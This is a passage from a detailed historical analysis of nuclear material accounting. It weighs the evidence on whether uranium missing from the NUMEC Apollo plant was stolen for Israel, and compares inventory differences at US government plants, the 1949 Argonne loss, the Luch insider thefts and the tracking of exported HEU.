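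Miller's calculation applies to a plant at full capacity, and Japan recovered no additional plutonium by reprocessing in 2025, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). But the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary still gives an expected error of 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. Kuperman and colleagues also criticise the agency for replacing a target it could not meet with an easier one based on what its measurements could achieve. The agency later dropped the easier target too.

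Miller suggested weekly balances, which in theory could detect the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to measure most of the material while it was still moving through the pipes. The benefit would then depend on how accurate those measurements are.

The main reply to these critics is that inspectors do not depend on the balance alone. The IAEA treats accountancy as the fundamental measure and supplements it with containment and surveillance. Inspectors seal containers so they can tell if someone has opened them, and use cameras to watch places material would have to pass through. Plants can also continuously monitor the levels, temperatures and flows in their tanks.

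These methods can detect a removal too small to affect the balance and can help explain a large MUF. The missing plutonium at THORP was in a highly radioactive liquid inside a heavily shielded cell, so a thief could not simply have carried it out. Fresh HEU powder, like that at Apollo, is much less radioactive and easier to carry, so it needs closer monitoring at the exits.

Seals are most useful on material in storage, since workers have to open the containers they are using. Kuperman and colleagues acknowledge that seals and cameras are useful, but argue that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and tanks for inspectors to cover. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) reports that most of the surveillance systems did not yet transmit their data in real time, although the IAEA was working to change this. Process monitoring depends on people to maintain the instruments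 and act on their readings, a weakness that THORP exposed.

It is also hard to say how much of the gap these measures fill. Burr and Hamada (2013) point out in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* that accountancy is the only safeguard whose benefits are routinely quantified. An inspector can calculate that a material balance has a 6 percent chance of detecting a loss, but has no comparable figure for the cameras and seals around the material.

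## Was the uranium stolen? The investigations and their evidence

A material balance cannot distinguish theft from loss, so finding out what had happened to the Apollo uranium required other evidence, such as witnesses, shipping records or traces of the uranium somewhere else. Several US agencies investigated between 1965 and the early 1980s. None of them saw all the evidence, and the FBI was not told to investigate the missing uranium itself until 1976.

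### The AEC's inquiry

In 1965 the AEC treated the shortage mainly as an accounting problem. Its staff questioned NUMEC employees, but according to *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* (Gilinsky, 2013), the AEC lawyer in charge made sure that they took no written statements and did not pursue signs of a crime. Mattson, a former official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found no sign that the AEC or the FBI had looked for evidence of theft at the time. He and Victor Gilinsky, who was a member of the NRC in the 1970s, both believe that Israel stole the uranium, so they are participants in the dispute as well as sources.

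On February 14, 1966, AEC staff advised the commissioners to tell Congress that the agency had no evidence or suspicion of diversion, but could not "say unequivocally that the material had not been diverted". The same day, the AEC chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that an FBI inquiry was not warranted without evidence or suspicion of a crime. His reasoning was circular, because an FBI inquiry was the most likely way to find such evidence.

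Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) argue in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that the AEC also feared that publicity would draw attention to its weak control over bomb material in private hands, and that this attention could set back its plans for nuclear power.

### The FBI and Zalman Shapiro

The FBI accepted the AEC's view that poor accounting probably explained the missing uranium. Its agents interviewed Shapiro on June 15, 1966, but only to find out whether he should have registered as the agent of a foreign government. He described ISORAD, NUMEC's joint venture with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, and his meetings with officials about it. The agents did not ask him about the uranium.

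The CIA became interested in the case because of Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme, which centred on a reactor near the town of Dimona. It suspected that Israel had obtained highly enriched uranium and wanted to know where from. Because the law did not allow the CIA to investigate inside the United States, its director, Richard Helms, asked the attorney general on April 2, 1968, for a discreet investigation of Shapiro's relationship with the Israeli government. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, approved the request but noted, "I doubt advisability of getting into this".

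The FBI tapped Shapiro's telephones without a warrant and watched him for about a year. It learned a good deal about his contacts but much less about the uranium. In November 1968, for example, ten men met an Israeli scientific attaché at Shapiro's home, and Shapiro later told the AEC that they had discussed how to help Israel with technical problems. But in January 1969 the FBI's Pittsburgh office reported that it had not determined whether uranium had been diverted. The few people it had interviewed, including former NUMEC employees, had suspicions but no concrete information.

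Hoover then treated the case as a security clearance matter and asked the AEC what it would do about Shapiro's clearances and NUMEC's classified contracts. The AEC interviewed Shapiro in August 1969 and decided to take no action for the time being. In September, Hoover told Helms that the FBI was ending its active investigation. The dispute over Shapiro's clearance continued until 1971, when the AEC's commissioners found him a job at Westinghouse that did not require a clearance.

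### The inquiries of 1976 to 1980

James Conran, an NRC engineer, revived the case by complaining in 1975 that he could not get information about NUMEC. The NRC asked the CIA for a briefing. In February 1976 Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a small group of NRC officials that he believed the missing uranium had gone to Israel.

Nobody is known to have recorded the briefing, and the people who attended it drew different conclusions. McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues (1978) collected their accounts for the NRC in *Inquiry into Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations*. Commissioner Richard Kennedy recalled "a series of hypotheses, one building on another". Peter Strauss, then the NRC's general counsel, thought that the CIA's information, if accurate, made a strong circumstantial case, with missing material, a motive and an opportunity. John Davis,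 an inspection official, listened for facts about how uranium had left the plant and heard none.

The NRC's chairman took the matter to the White House. Attorney General Edward Levi reviewed the files and told President Gerald Ford that the FBI had never investigated the shortage, so the Justice Department could not say that there was no evidence of a crime. He listed ten possible offences. Some concerned the removal of uranium, while others, such as concealing a crime, could have applied to federal officials. Levi ordered an investigation, and over the next four years FBI agents interviewed Shapiro, AEC officials and former employees about events more than ten years old, but nobody was ever charged.

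Congress also asked the General Accounting Office to re-examine the case. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* quotes the auditors' December 1978 report, in which they complained that the CIA and the FBI had continually denied them documents. The auditors could not say whether uranium had been diverted. FBI agents had told them that circumstantial information might lead someone to conclude that it had, but that there was no substantive proof.

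### What officials meant by "no evidence"

On July 29, 1977, Lee Gossick, the NRC's senior staff official, told a House subcommittee that the NRC had no evidence that a significant amount of nuclear material had been stolen. Representative Paul Tsongas asked whether it had any evidence that the material had not been stolen. Gossick replied that the NRC did not rely on accounting alone, because plants also had physical security. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council objected that the security records could not settle the question either.

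Gossick had not attended the CIA's briefing, because his colleagues thought he had no need to know. He was repeating a position the NRC had inherited from the AEC. Four days later, Gilinsky objected to the same claim in an NRC report on missing material and asked for the words "no conclusive evidence". When asked why, he answered, "Because there is evidence." Kennedy asked about this evidence and, when Gilinsky pressed him, said he meant tangible evidence. Gilinsky thought that definition too narrow. The report had already gone to the printers, so they agreed to apply the statement only to the years from 1968 on. The narrower statement was easier to defend, but it no longer covered the Apollo shortage of 1965.

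Commissioner Gilinsky counted as evidence any information that gave reason to believe uranium had been stolen, while others wanted facts showing that it had left the plant. McTiernan and colleagues concluded that the phrase "no evidence" was ambiguous enough to mislead, but found that Gossick had not intentionally misrepresented the facts.

A report of "no evidence" counts against theft only if the search was thorough enough that it would probably have found some. At Apollo, the AEC had not measured what was in NUMEC's shipments, and the FBI had not asked the workers about the shortage while their memories were fresh. Finding the missing uranium in waste that investigators could date, for example, would have been positive evidence against theft. Robert Fri, who ran the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), one of the AEC's successors, conceded to Congress in August 1977 that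 the accounts could not prove a negative "unless it involves only piece parts that we can count".

### Secrecy between the agencies

Fri gave that testimony ten days after the CIA briefed him on NUMEC. He said that in his view the classified and unclassified evidence showed no diversion, and that he knew of no intelligence agency that disagreed. The Department of Energy's inspector general later investigated whether Fri and two colleagues had lied to Congress.

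CIA officials had argued among themselves about how much to share. In April 1977 the agency's general counsel, Anthony Lapham, questioned a decision not to discuss its intelligence with the FBI or ERDA. He pointed out that ERDA's conclusion was hard to reconcile with that intelligence. The next month Theodore Shackley, a senior CIA official, briefed two FBI agents, but he acknowledged in his notes that the CIA had not given the FBI all the details.

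ERDA also withheld information from the NRC. In April 1977 an ERDA official confirmed to an NRC task force that ERDA held a joint file of FBI, CIA and AEC material on Apollo, but he would not provide it because he did not think the NRC needed to know what was in it. He added that the file was irrelevant, since other information showed "no proof of diversion", but the task force could not check this against the file.

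The White House also had a foreign policy reason for secrecy. On August 2, 1977, when the secretary of state was about to visit the Middle East, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski warned President Jimmy Carter that it would be difficult to keep public attention on ERDA's technical arguments and away from the CIA's information.

These barriers left each agency relying on another's incomplete work. The FBI did not investigate in 1966 because the AEC saw no sign of a crime, and ERDA later cited the AEC's findings as reassurance. The CIA had the strongest suspicions, but it could not question anyone at Apollo, and it withheld some of what it knew from the agencies that could.

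### NUMEC's business with Israel

NUMEC acted as a commercial agent for Israeli government bodies. Through ISORAD it worked on using radiation to kill insects in fruit, and it sent Israel large shipments. The chairman of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission sat on ISORAD's small board. Gilinsky points out that the shipments were big enough to hide uranium and that the government did not check them. Israel also had a motive. In the early and mid-1960s it did not yet have plutonium from Dimona, and it could have used highly enriched uranium in bombs or as reactor fuel to make plutonium faster.

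Shapiro and some of NUMEC's investors actively supported Israel. This is not evidence of theft, since many Americans did so openly and lawfully. The business ties are more relevant because they provided a regular route for heavy equipment. In November 1968 an FBI source described how NUMEC packed its food irradiators and said it would have been simple to send large amounts of uranium to Israel inside them "with no questions asked". The source was describing what NUMEC could have done, not something he had seen.

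Gilinsky also mentions a 600-pound package, listed as neutron sources (devices used in research and measurement), that NUMEC delivered to the Israeli airline El Al in December 1963. He adds that more highly enriched uranium went missing in 1963 than in any other year. But neutron sources often travel in heavy shielding, so the weight is not suspicious in itself. The date is also weak evidence, because the General Accounting Office found in 1967 that NUMEC's records could not show when the losses occurred. Nobody has produced a record or measurement showing that any particular shipment to Israel contained missing uranium.

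### The visitors of September 1968

On September 10, 1968, four Israelis visited the Apollo plant with the AEC's permission. NUMEC gave their names correctly, but the job descriptions for three of them were misleading.

| Visitor | Description given to the AEC | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Avraham Hermoni | Scientific counsellor at the embassy | The same; previously technical director of Israel's weapons development authority |
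| Rafael Eitan | Chemist, Ministry of Defense | Senior intelligence officer who had led the capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann |
| Avraham Bendor | Department of Electronics | Officer of Shin Bet, the internal security service, which he later headed |
| Ephraim Biegun | Department of Electronics | Head of an intelligence service's technical department |

Mattson places Biegun in Shin Bet, while Gilinsky places him in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. Both also consider Eitan's later career important, because in the 1980s he ran Jonathan Pollard, an American naval analyst who spied for Israel.

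NUMEC told the AEC that the visitors had come to discuss generators that turn the heat of decaying plutonium-238 into electricity. Some evidence supports this. Shapiro wrote to Seaborg that autumn about the rules for exporting such generators, and Seaborg replied with the AEC's conditions. The FBI also learned that at the end of September Hermoni and Biegun still wanted to go ahead with a project. According to Gilinsky, the generators' stated use was to power security fences around Israel's water systems. A security service might have been interested in that, but it would not have needed to disguise its officers as a chemist and electronics staff.

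Gilinsky finds it impossible to believe that Shapiro did not know who Eitan was, and suggests that Bendor's experience suited him to planning how to move material out of the plant, but this is speculation. The visit came almost three years after the AEC calculated the shortage, so it cannot explain how that uranium disappeared. It is good evidence that Israeli intelligence was interested in NUMEC, but the interest could have been in technology, uranium or both.

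### Uranium near Dimona

The CIA reportedly collected environmental samples in Israel in about 1968 and found traces of highly enriched uranium. Measuring the proportions of isotopes in such traces shows how highly the uranium was enriched and may indicate which plant enriched it. If the traces came from uranium that NUMEC had handled and that the United States had never sent to Israel, they would be the best evidence of theft.

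The public knows about the samples only at second hand. In June 1978 two Department of Energy inspectors interviewed Seaborg. He wrote in a memo that day that they had told him enriched uranium identifiable as Portsmouth's had been picked up in Israel. In January 1979 the Washington Star reported a similar account from Alfred Starbird, a retired general who had attended the CIA's briefing for ERDA. The CIA has not released the laboratory results or named the laboratory.

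The enrichment level matters because the United States had legally sent Israel uranium enriched to 93 percent for a research reactor at Nahal Soreq, about 100 kilometres from Dimona. Seaborg's memo includes the suggestion that the sample could have come from official sales, though it is unclear whether he or the inspectors made it. Edward Giller, another general at the CIA's briefing, also mentioned the authorised shipments and warned that information from human sources might be wrong.

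Mattson replies that the uranium near Dimona was 97.7 percent enriched. Portsmouth was the only plant that produced uranium at that level. All of it went into American naval reactor fuel, and NUMEC processed some of it. Traces at 97.7 percent could not have come from the fuel at Nahal Soreq. But Mattson presents the figure as fact in some places and as a possibility in others. Of the documents he published, he identifies only Seaborg's memo as confirming the presence of Portsmouth uranium near Dimona, and the passage he quotes from it does not give an enrichment level.

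The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in a 1991 book that Duckett and other investigators had acknowledged that there was no meaningful correlation between the traces and NUMEC's uranium. Mattson rejects this. Gilinsky is more cautious about the samples than about the case as a whole. He says they would firmly indicate theft if they were good enough to identify the unusually high enrichment.

Even a confirmed figure of 97.7 percent would not establish which company the uranium came from or how much was taken. The Astronuclear uranium was about 93 percent enriched, so the traces would have to come from NUMEC's naval work or from another company in the naval fuel programme. The figure would still rule out the main innocent explanation, and the CIA could settle that part of the dispute by publishing the result.

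### The loading dock

On March 21, 1980, a former employee told the FBI what he had seen one night in late March or early April 1965. He said he had stepped onto the Apollo loading dock for some air and seen a foreman and a driver loading "stove pipes" into unfamiliar steel cabinets on a flatbed truck. Each pipe contained three or four of the canisters that the plant normally used for highly enriched uranium. Shapiro was pacing around the dock. The employee read on the shipping order that the equipment was going to Israel by ship, before someone snatched the clipboard away and an armed guard ordered him to leave. The next day, he said, the personnel manager threatened to fire him if he talked.

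This is the only detailed account from someone who claimed to have seen a suspicious shipment being loaded. The witness gave a destination and a method, and said NUMEC's president was present. The account also fits the earlier tip about hiding uranium in irradiators. Other former employees told the FBI about unusual truck shipments to Israeli vessels near New York.

The witness gave his account fifteen years later. Babcock & Wilcox, the plant's new owner, had dismissed him in 1978, and he still had a dispute with the company. He recognised the type of canister but did not see inside. NUMEC had ordinary business in Israel, so a truck with Israeli paperwork was not unusual. He said he had kept quiet because he had a large family to support, which is believable but cannot be checked.

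The timing also raises a difficulty, because Oak Ridge's inventory in September 1964, about six months before the night he described, had already found a large provisional gap in the Astronuclear account. One truck in the spring of 1965 could not have caused that gap, though it could have been one of several shipments or have carried uranium that someone had set aside earlier. The FBI should have been able to check his story against shipping records and the memories of the foreman and the driver. Mattson does not know why the FBI stopped considering the allegations, and Gilinsky says it does not appear to have followed them up.

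### Carelessness, and the uranium in the building

Charles Keller, who led Oak Ridge's oversight of Apollo's accounts and took part in the inventory of November 1965, thought theft was unlikely. He told the FBI in 1979 that his "gut feeling" was that NUMEC had probably lost most of the uranium through mishandling and sloppy operations. He thought removing 50 kilograms would have required a great deal of collusion. But he also said there was no way to tell how or where the uranium had gone, and that a thief would choose "exactly this kind of operation".

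Keller knew the plant well, so his opinion carries some weight. On collusion, however, NRC staff later concluded that the material would have been relatively easy to remove. Poor records make both explanations more plausible, because they increase the chance of accidental loss and make theft harder to notice.

If NUMEC had been careless, some of the uranium should still have been in the plant. Babcock & Wilcox began taking Apollo apart in 1978, and workers recovered uranium from the equipment and the structure. In May 1982 the NRC sent the FBI a summary, which Mattson reproduces:

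| | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Cumulative inventory difference, 1957 to 1978 | 463 |
| Recovered during dismantling | 95 |
| Remaining difference | 368 |
| Estimated to be in the walls and floors | 31 |
| **Still missing** | **337** |

The 126 kilograms found or estimated in the building is more than the whole unexplained shortage of 1965. But the plant handled highly enriched uranium for thirteen more years, and nobody could tell when the uranium had lodged in the pipes and floors. The find therefore doesn't solve the mystery, although some people have concluded that it does. It still seems relevant to whether there was a theft, though Gilinsky argues that it has no bearing on the question. It shows that the building could hold far more uranium than the AEC's inventories had found, which makes accidental loss a more likely explanation for part of the shortage.

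The Department of Energy later published different totals: 269 kilograms through 1968 and 76 kilograms afterwards, 345 in all. Mattson considers this close to the NRC's 337. The two figures agree only if the department had already subtracted most of the uranium found in the building, which he does not establish. Gilinsky treats the 269 and the 76 as the losses from each period of operation. If he is right, the uranium found in the building must still be subtracted, which would leave about 219 kilograms missing instead of 337.

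The 269 kilograms may also include known losses. Mattson describes the figure as the later value of the 178 kilograms in the AEC's 1965 survey, and those 178 kilograms included about 84 kilograms of known losses. If the two figures do belong to the same series, a good part of the 269 kilograms went into the river or up the stack. Gilinsky notes, however, that some of the uranium recovered from the building may already have been written off as a known loss, in which case subtracting it again would make the missing amount look too small.

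Gilinsky and Mattson put the missing amount at more than 330 kilograms by 1968. This conflicts with the department's figure of 269 kilograms for that date and is close to the total missing over the plant's whole life. The safest conclusion is that at least 200 kilograms were unaccounted for when the Apollo plant closed, and that nobody has worked out how much of this was ordinary waste.

Gilinsky's better argument is that the plant lost more than 2 percent of the highly enriched uranium it processed up to the end of 1968, and less than 0.2 percent in the following ten years. A theft that ended when the original managers left would explain the drop, but so would more careful new owners with more settled processes and closer supervision, so the drop does not favour theft over carelessness by much.

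### The burial ground in Parks Township

More of Apollo's uranium is in waste that NUMEC and its successors buried between 1960 and 1970 in Parks Township, a few miles from the plant. The 44-acre site, now called the Shallow Land Disposal Area, has ten trenches containing highly enriched uranium and other hazardous materials, according to *Cleanup of Parks Township nuclear waste dump to begin next summer* (Troy, 2024). The Army Corps of Engineers first tried to clean up the site in 2011 but stopped after finding serious safety problems.

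The Corps resumed digging on April 7, 2026, starting with Trench 8 (Byrne, 2026, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Begins Excavation at Shallow Land Disposal Area*). The announcement does not give a figure for the uranium in the trenches. Napsha (2025), in *Army Corps says Parks Township nuclear waste remediation should be safe*, reported 33,000 cubic yards of waste, all bound for Utah. TribLive reported that the work should take about six years, and Troy (2024), in *Prep work for Parks Township nuclear waste cleanup about halfway done*, gave an expected cost of more than half a billion dollars.

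The excavation could provide new evidence if the Corps measures how much U-235 is in each trench and how enriched the uranium is. Finding several tens of kilograms of 93 percent enriched uranium in a trench from the early 1960s would strongly support Shapiro's original explanation that NUMEC had buried the missing material. Finding only a small amount would not prove theft, because uranium could also have left in waste water or stayed in the building. Workers will be sorting the waste to dispose of it safely, not to account for the missing uranium, and mixed or undated waste may be impossible to match to the 1965 shortage.

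### Shapiro's denial and the divided officials

Shapiro always denied any diversion. In June 1977 he told FBI agents that he knew of none and that anyone's chances of carrying one out were minuscule. He also said he had never knowingly been in contact with foreign intelligence officers. The agents did not ask him about Hermoni, Eitan or the others by name. In December 1978, with three lawyers present, he answered questions from Representative Morris Udall at length, but not under oath. Mattson believes Shapiro's answers contained errors and inconsistencies. Shapiro died in 2016 at age 96.

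The absence of charges is only limited evidence in his favor. Mattson suggests that prosecutors may have been unable to use the wiretaps, that the CIA may have refused to reveal its sources, or that the decision may have been political. The simpler explanation is that the FBI could not prove that anyone had removed any uranium. Its agents told Shackley in May 1977 that they had no hard evidence.

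Seaborg generally defended Shapiro and wrote in his later books that there were other explanations for the missing uranium. The inspectors who interviewed him in 1978 said nobody with a scientific background believed a theft had happened. At the CIA, a 1972 memorandum called diversion a "distinct possibility", and by 1976 Duckett was convinced of it. But the General Accounting Office found that professional opinion within the agency was divided, and Shackley told congressional staff that the CIA had no facts "which would stand up in court". Gilinsky considers the case proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Mattson, who has worked with him on it for years, describes the evidence as strong but not incontrovertible.

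Shackley explained part of this disagreement to Senator John Glenn in 1977. He said the FBI wanted evidence for a criminal case, while the CIA wanted to improve an intelligence estimate, which can rest on a judgement of what is likely. The published evidence makes theft a serious possibility, because Israel had a motive, NUMEC had a route for getting uranium there, and the AEC's controls would probably have missed it. It does not show that any of the missing uranium reached Israel. John Marcum of Carter's National Security Council staff, who had heard the CIA's evidence, called its case "persuasive, though not conclusive".

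## Losses and thefts at plants that governments ran themselves

The government owned the uranium at Apollo, but a private company held it. The government also owned the plants that enriched uranium and made weapons from it, and those plants could not account for all of their uranium either. By September 1996, the unexplained differences at government sites totaled about 1.6 tonnes of U-235, slightly more than the total for all the country's commercial plants.

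Cost-type contractors ran most of these sites. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the AEC, lists Union Carbide as the contractor at the Oak Ridge production plants and the University of Chicago at the Argonne National Laboratory. The contractors' employees handled the uranium day to day, but they worked in government buildings and under AEC rules. The government therefore came much closer to custody of the uranium than it did at Apollo.

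### Inventory differences at government and commercial plants

The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001) gives the most complete figures, though only for HEU. It uses the newer American term for MUF, "inventory difference". A positive figure is an apparent loss.

| Government site | Difference (kg of U-235) | Commercial site | Difference (kg of U-235) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee | 1,017 | NUMEC, Apollo | 345 |
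| Portsmouth, Ohio | 353 | Nuclear Fuel Services | 325 |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | 308 | Babcock & Wilcox, naval fuel | 163 |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 116 | Texas Instruments | 134 |
| K-25, Tennessee | 113 | United Nuclear, chemical plant | 105 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | −422 | General Atomic | 57 |
| All others | 126 | All others | 415 |
| **Total** | **1,611** | **Total** | **1,544** |

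The differences at the government's enrichment plants look much smaller as a share of output. Portsmouth produced about 509 tonnes of U-235 in HEU, and its difference was 0.07 percent of that. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, produced about 349 tonnes, and its difference was 0.03 percent. At Apollo, the unexplained shortage in 1965 was 0.64 percent of the U-235 received.

These percentages make the enrichment plants look better than they should, because the differences leave out the cascades, the chains of equipment that did the enriching. The average enrichment inside a cascade was between about 0.7 and 5 percent, and the Department of Energy had no practical way to work out how much of a cascade's difference was HEU. The percentages therefore compare losses in the rest of the plant with the output of the whole plant. Apollo's figure includes all the plant's chemical processing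 and scrap recovery, where uranium is much easier to lose.

Y-12 is a better match for a fuel plant because it processed uranium and made weapon parts. The amount it enriched doesn't show how much it handled, since it enriched only 1.2 tonnes of U-235 to HEU levels, all in the 1940s, and later worked on uranium from other plants. Its difference of 1,017 kilograms would equal Apollo's 0.64 percent if it had handled about 159 tonnes of U-235, which is less than a fifth of the 859 tonnes in all the HEU the country produced. Y-12 probably handled more than 159 tonnes over fifty years, which would make its rate lower than Apollo's, but this comparison relies on a guess about its throughput.

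*Highly Enriched Uranium* reports that government sites also wrote off about 2.4 tonnes of U-235 as normal operating losses, and commercial sites about 2.5 tonnes. With inventory differences included, each group lost or could not find about 4 tonnes. The government sites handled far more uranium, so the share they lost or could not find was probably smaller.

The commercial plants accumulated 995 of their 1,544 kilograms before 1968, while the AEC still left most of the accounting to the companies. The department says that poorer measurements and less rigorous accounting before the mid-1970s contributed significantly to the national total, which includes the government's own plants. Stricter rules for companies therefore don't fully explain the improvement at commercial plants.

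### Why an inventory difference is not a theft

Savannah River appears to have gained 422 kilograms of U-235. The site's reactors used HEU as fuel, and staff had to calculate how much U-235 the reactors had consumed. The department puts the total at about 51 tonnes, so an error of less than 1 percent in that calculation could account for the whole gain.

The Department of Energy's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1978) gives this explanation for a gain of 42.1 kilograms at Savannah River over six months of 1977. Such gains also reduce the national total. Without Savannah River, the government's difference would be 2,033 kilograms instead of 1,611.

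Other differences came from moving uranium between categories. Portsmouth reported a loss of 25.7 kilograms in the same six months, slightly more than the IAEA's "significant quantity". Over 60 percent of it came from a decision to blend HEU scrap with less enriched material so that the plant could process it economically. The blend was below 20 percent enrichment, so its U-235 moved from the HEU account to another. The department attributed the rest, up to about 10 kilograms, to uncertainty in measurement and sampling.

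Argonne reported a loss of 13.5 kilograms for those months. Some of it came from an old error in calculating how much fuel a reactor had used. The rest came from differences between shippers' and receivers' measurements, which the laboratory had wrongly recorded as normal operating losses. The reported loss therefore does not mean that any uranium left Argonne in 1977.

The age of the records adds to the uncertainty. The AEC did not automate its accounts until 1969, and many earlier records survive only as summaries. The department once gave K-25's cumulative difference as a gain of 43 kilograms, then corrected it to a loss of 113 after finding that the first figure was for 1987 alone. It also raised its estimate of all the HEU produced in the United States from 994 to 1,045 tonnes of uranium. The earlier estimate had left out several periods of production, which the department discovered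 only when it tried to draw up a national material balance. Inside Defense reported that the government had also reduced its figure for the cumulative plutonium difference from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes, a change equal to fifty significant quantities.

The national balance for U-235 eventually agreed with the actual inventory at 620.3 tonnes, after the department had subtracted the 3.2 tonnes of inventory differences as if they were an ordinary removal. The agreement is therefore evidence that the books are consistent, but it cannot show where those 3.2 tonnes went.

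The 1978 report acknowledged that accounting statistics alone could not rule out theft. The department also relied on guards and material controls. It had explanations for the differences and no physical signs of an attempted theft, so it concluded that no significant theft had occurred. In its later history, the department said that no HEU had been stolen in the United States. That conclusion depends on whether the guards and controls would have detected a careful insider.

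Secrecy may have been justified, but it gave outsiders little chance to check the government's accounts and left the government as the main judge of whether its own uranium was missing. The 1978 report left out Y-12 and Rocky Flats to protect classified information about weapons, although these plants turned out to have two of the three largest inventory differences among government sites. The department released historical figures for its own plants in 1994.

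*Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding Against the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1980 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticized the controls at federal plants that recovered uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. The plants could not accurately measure the material in fuel rods or in waste, and their accounts were not timely. The auditors doubted that anyone would discover a diversion before the thief could convert the material for use in a weapon. The Department of Energy was relying on physical security to make up for weak accounts, and had not determined how weak they were.

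### The bottle at Argonne

In 1949, long before the Apollo case, the government faced questions about a small amount of U-235 that disappeared from Argonne, a laboratory near Chicago. The government owned both the laboratory and the material, so the case is a test of whether government custody prevents losses.

Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, announced on June 2 that searchers had found the bottle that had held the uranium, almost empty, in a buried box (Chronicle (Levin), *Mystery Of Missing Uranium In U.S.A.*, 1949). Someone had apparently tipped the contents into a refuse container by mistake. Analysis showed that the little uranium oxide still stuck to the bottle was identical to the missing material. About an eighth of an ounce, or 3.5 grams, was still missing, and McMahon hoped that workers at Oak Ridge would recover it from the refuse. He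 said the loss appeared to be due to "carelessness and negligence".

The loss became part of a wider political fight. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican, had accused the AEC of "incredible mismanagement" and wanted its chairman, David Lilienthal, dismissed. Among other things, he said Lilienthal had given 3,280 people access to restricted information before the FBI had investigated them. Members of Congress also questioned Lilienthal about scholarships for Communists and shipments of radioactive isotopes abroad. According to Time, he admitted some mistakes and had to answer for Argonne's delay in reporting the loss.

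After four months, the Joint Committee cleared Lilienthal and the AEC of mismanagement, Time reported. Six of the committee's Republicans voted against the report, while the ten Democrats praised the AEC at length. The verdict covered the AEC's whole record, and members split largely along party lines, so it is poor evidence about the quality of Argonne's accounts.

Government custody did not stop someone from throwing the uranium away, and the AEC still depended on the laboratory to report the loss. But the searchers had an advantage over the investigators at Apollo, which had more to do with the form of the material than with who owned the building. They were looking for a particular bottle and could compare the residue in it with a known material. NUMEC's missing uranium had passed through many containers and machines, and nobody could say which can or batch to look for.

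### Leonid Smirnov and the Luch plant

Leonid Smirnov's thefts are a better test of accounting, because the state owned both the uranium and the plant. Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. In 1992 Russia's inflation was ruining him, and he wanted money for a new stove and refrigerator, according to PBS.

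Between May and September, he waited for his colleagues to go out to smoke, then took a little HEU. He carried it out in small vials in his pocket, past doors that had no radiation detectors, and kept it in a jar on his balcony. Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, an interview whose title gives the wrong first name, puts each theft at 50 to 70 grams. He would have needed between 21 and 30 thefts of that size to collect his total of about 1.5 kilograms. Other accounts give smaller amounts for each theft, which would mean more thefts.

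Potter and Sokova (2002) put the enrichment at 90 percent. The jar therefore held about 1.35 kilograms of U-235, roughly a twentieth of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. At the same rate, Smirnov would have needed almost eight years to steal that much.

He succeeded because the plant allowed for some "irretrievable loss" in processing. In PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, he said he knew he could take 3 percent of the recycled uranium without arousing suspicion. At that rate, about 50 kilograms of recycled material would have covered everything he stole. The allowance was meant to reflect real losses, but an insider who knew it could also use it to work out how much he could steal.

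Smirnov was also responsible for weighing and inventorying uranium waste. A plant can make this kind of theft harder by having someone else check the waste and by basing the loss allowance on measurements instead of a standard percentage. The Department of Energy later required its contractors to separate the people who processed material from those who accounted for it. Door detectors might also have caught him, even if the accounts had not.

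Luch's accounts never revealed the theft. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police arrested Smirnov in October 1992 because they suspected him of stealing equipment, and only then found the uranium. If he had not come under suspicion for something else, the missing uranium would have remained in Luch's books as normal loss. He had no particular buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed. In a review published by PBS, Russian prosecutors counted about ten criminal cases of nuclear theft over four years, which includes only thieves who were caught. The prosecutors blamed gaps in accounting and storage, including the practice of keeping records in whole kilograms.

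Russia was in an economic crisis in 1992, so Luch does not represent every government plant. But the case shows that a state can own and hold nuclear material and still fail to notice a theft. Smirnov needed no help from a foreign government or a company's managers.

### American uranium abroad

The United States had the opposite problem with the HEU it supplied to other countries for research and power reactors, because foreign governments and companies had custody of it. The United States sold or leased this material under agreements that gave it continuing legal rights, such as the right to approve a transfer to a third country. The case therefore tests how much an owner or supplier can learn from legal rights alone. It is not a pure test of ownership, because the United States had sold some of the uranium.

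In 1992 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 90 days to report where the exported HEU was and how its holders had used it. The GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) reports that American officials had verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still abroad in January 1993, or less than 7 percent. (These figures are for total uranium, not U-235.) American estimates matched the foreign holders' in 22 cases and disagreed in six, and in eight more the holders did not reply in time. The matches must have been mostly for small holdings.

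The commission said it was trying to resolve the disagreements, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had updated the report over the next eighteen years. In 2011 the auditors asked for a current list of American nuclear material abroad by country and site, and neither the Department of Energy nor the commission could provide one. The government's database accurately recorded exports, but the officials who ran it warned against using it to estimate how much material was still abroad.

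An export ledger goes out of date quickly. The Department of Energy counts a shipment under the first country that receives it, even if a French company then makes it into fuel for a Swiss reactor. Reactors also use up uranium. If the United States sends 100 kilograms abroad and gets 60 back as spent fuel, the ledger shows 40 kilograms still abroad, even though the reactor may have none left.

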